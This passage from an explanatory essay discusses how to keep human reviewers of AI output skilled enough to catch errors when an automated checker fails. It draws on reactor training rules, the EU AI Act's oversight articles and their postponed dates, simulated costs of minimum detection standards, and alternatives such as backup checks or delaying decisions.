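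For people who check AI output, Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of checking without the software, a regular test without it, and supervision for anyone returning after falling below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how much practice people need to reach a target detection rate, not on a number of hours. Marta might check ten letters a week with the automated checker off and take a test twice a year. If she returned from a long absence, a colleague would recheck her letters until she had caught up.

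### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly concerns how providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, design them. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, detect when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias.

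The article sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must each verify a match before an organisation acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

As Gan and Gan summarise it, Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

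Neither article sets a detection test, a required hit rate, a limit on false alarms or a retest after a year of AI use. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks in general list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether anyone can realistically do it at each decision.

Awareness of automation bias is also a weak standard, since Lyell and colleagues' students did badly despite a warning about the alerts. A planted-error test would be better evidence that a deployer's overseers are competent than a certificate of course attendance, although the Act doesn't require such a test.

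These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them, the National Law Review reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the changes affect both providers and deployers. If the benefits office were in the EU and its system counted as high-risk, the December 2027 date would probably apply, which leaves more than a year to test the caseworkers and establish a baseline.

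### Arguments over a minimum standard

A regulator could go further and require reviewers to catch, for example, at least 50% of wrong deadlines while the checker is unavailable, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

With such a standard, nobody has to estimate how often the checker will fail or for how long. Few organisations have seen enough failures to know. A standard would also protect applicants from an office that saves money on practice because its mistakes harm them rather than the office.

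Meeting the standard might not be expensive either. In Gan and Gan's simulation, a 50% standard adds no cost for organisations with the two weaker checkers, because they already keep enough skill. With the best checker, it raises the combined cost of practice, training and missed errors by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period. That is still less than the 1.203 and 1.835 that organisations with the weaker checkers pay. So an organisation could adopt the best checker, meet the standard and still save money, as long as the checker itself didn't cost too much more.

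But the cost rises steeply with the target. To catch 90% of errors without its checker, the organisation with the middle checker would need 3.4 times as much skill as it chooses to keep. Real offices would also have to pay for the tests. The simulation's parameters are invented, so the 15% figure can't be used to estimate what a real office would spend.

It would also be hard to apply a pass mark fairly to individuals. Suppose a reviewer must catch at least 8 of 16 planted errors. By chance, someone who catches 60% of errors in the long run would fail about 14% of the time, and someone who catches 40% would pass about 28% of the time. A standard based on the whole office's combined results would be much more reliable.

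A standard covers only the errors listed in it. If it lists wrong deadlines but not missing evidence, the office has a reason to train staff on deadlines and neglect missing evidence. Scores can then rise without any general improvement, as in Becker and colleagues' letter-search experiment. An office that writes its own test also has a reason to plant easy errors.

The reactor rules offer a partial answer to that last problem. The plant normally runs the examinations, but the regulator can ask to see them or administer its own. A regulator of AI oversight could likewise supply some of the planted errors and change the types of error without notice. This would make it harder to train for the test, but the test would still omit errors that nobody had thought of.

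### Other ways to protect people

Keeping reviewers in practice is one way to cope when the checker fails, but some others are faster. For example, the office could tell caseworkers to flag anything doubtful. In Gan and Gan's simulation, reviewers who had relied on the best checker would catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5% if the organisation accepted a false alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%. Someone would then have to recheck an additional 150 of every 1,000 clean letters.

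A second automated check could help as much. By the same formula, a backup no better than the weakest checker would raise those reviewers' detection rate from 21.5% to about 53% without any improvement in their skill. This assumes that the backup's evidence is independent of the reviewers' and that the backup still works when the main checker fails. Shi and colleagues found that different models' errors overlap, so these assumptions may not hold.

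If the decision can wait, delay can give better protection than either. The office could hold its letters until the checker is working again, and reviewers would then catch errors at their usual rate, including kinds that nobody had planted in a test. But applicants who need the money would have to wait for it, and some decisions, such as those about a hospital patient with a blood clot, can't wait for a software repair.

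A sensible standard would therefore limit how many errors get through and let the organisation decide how to stay within that limit. The benefits office might have to show that no more than half of the wrong deadlines in its drafts would reach applicants while the checker was unavailable. It could use practised caseworkers, a backup checker, a temporary hold on letters, or a combination of these. The office would have to rely more on its caseworkers' own skill, and test them more often, if decisions were more urgent or the backup shared more of the first checker's weaknesses.
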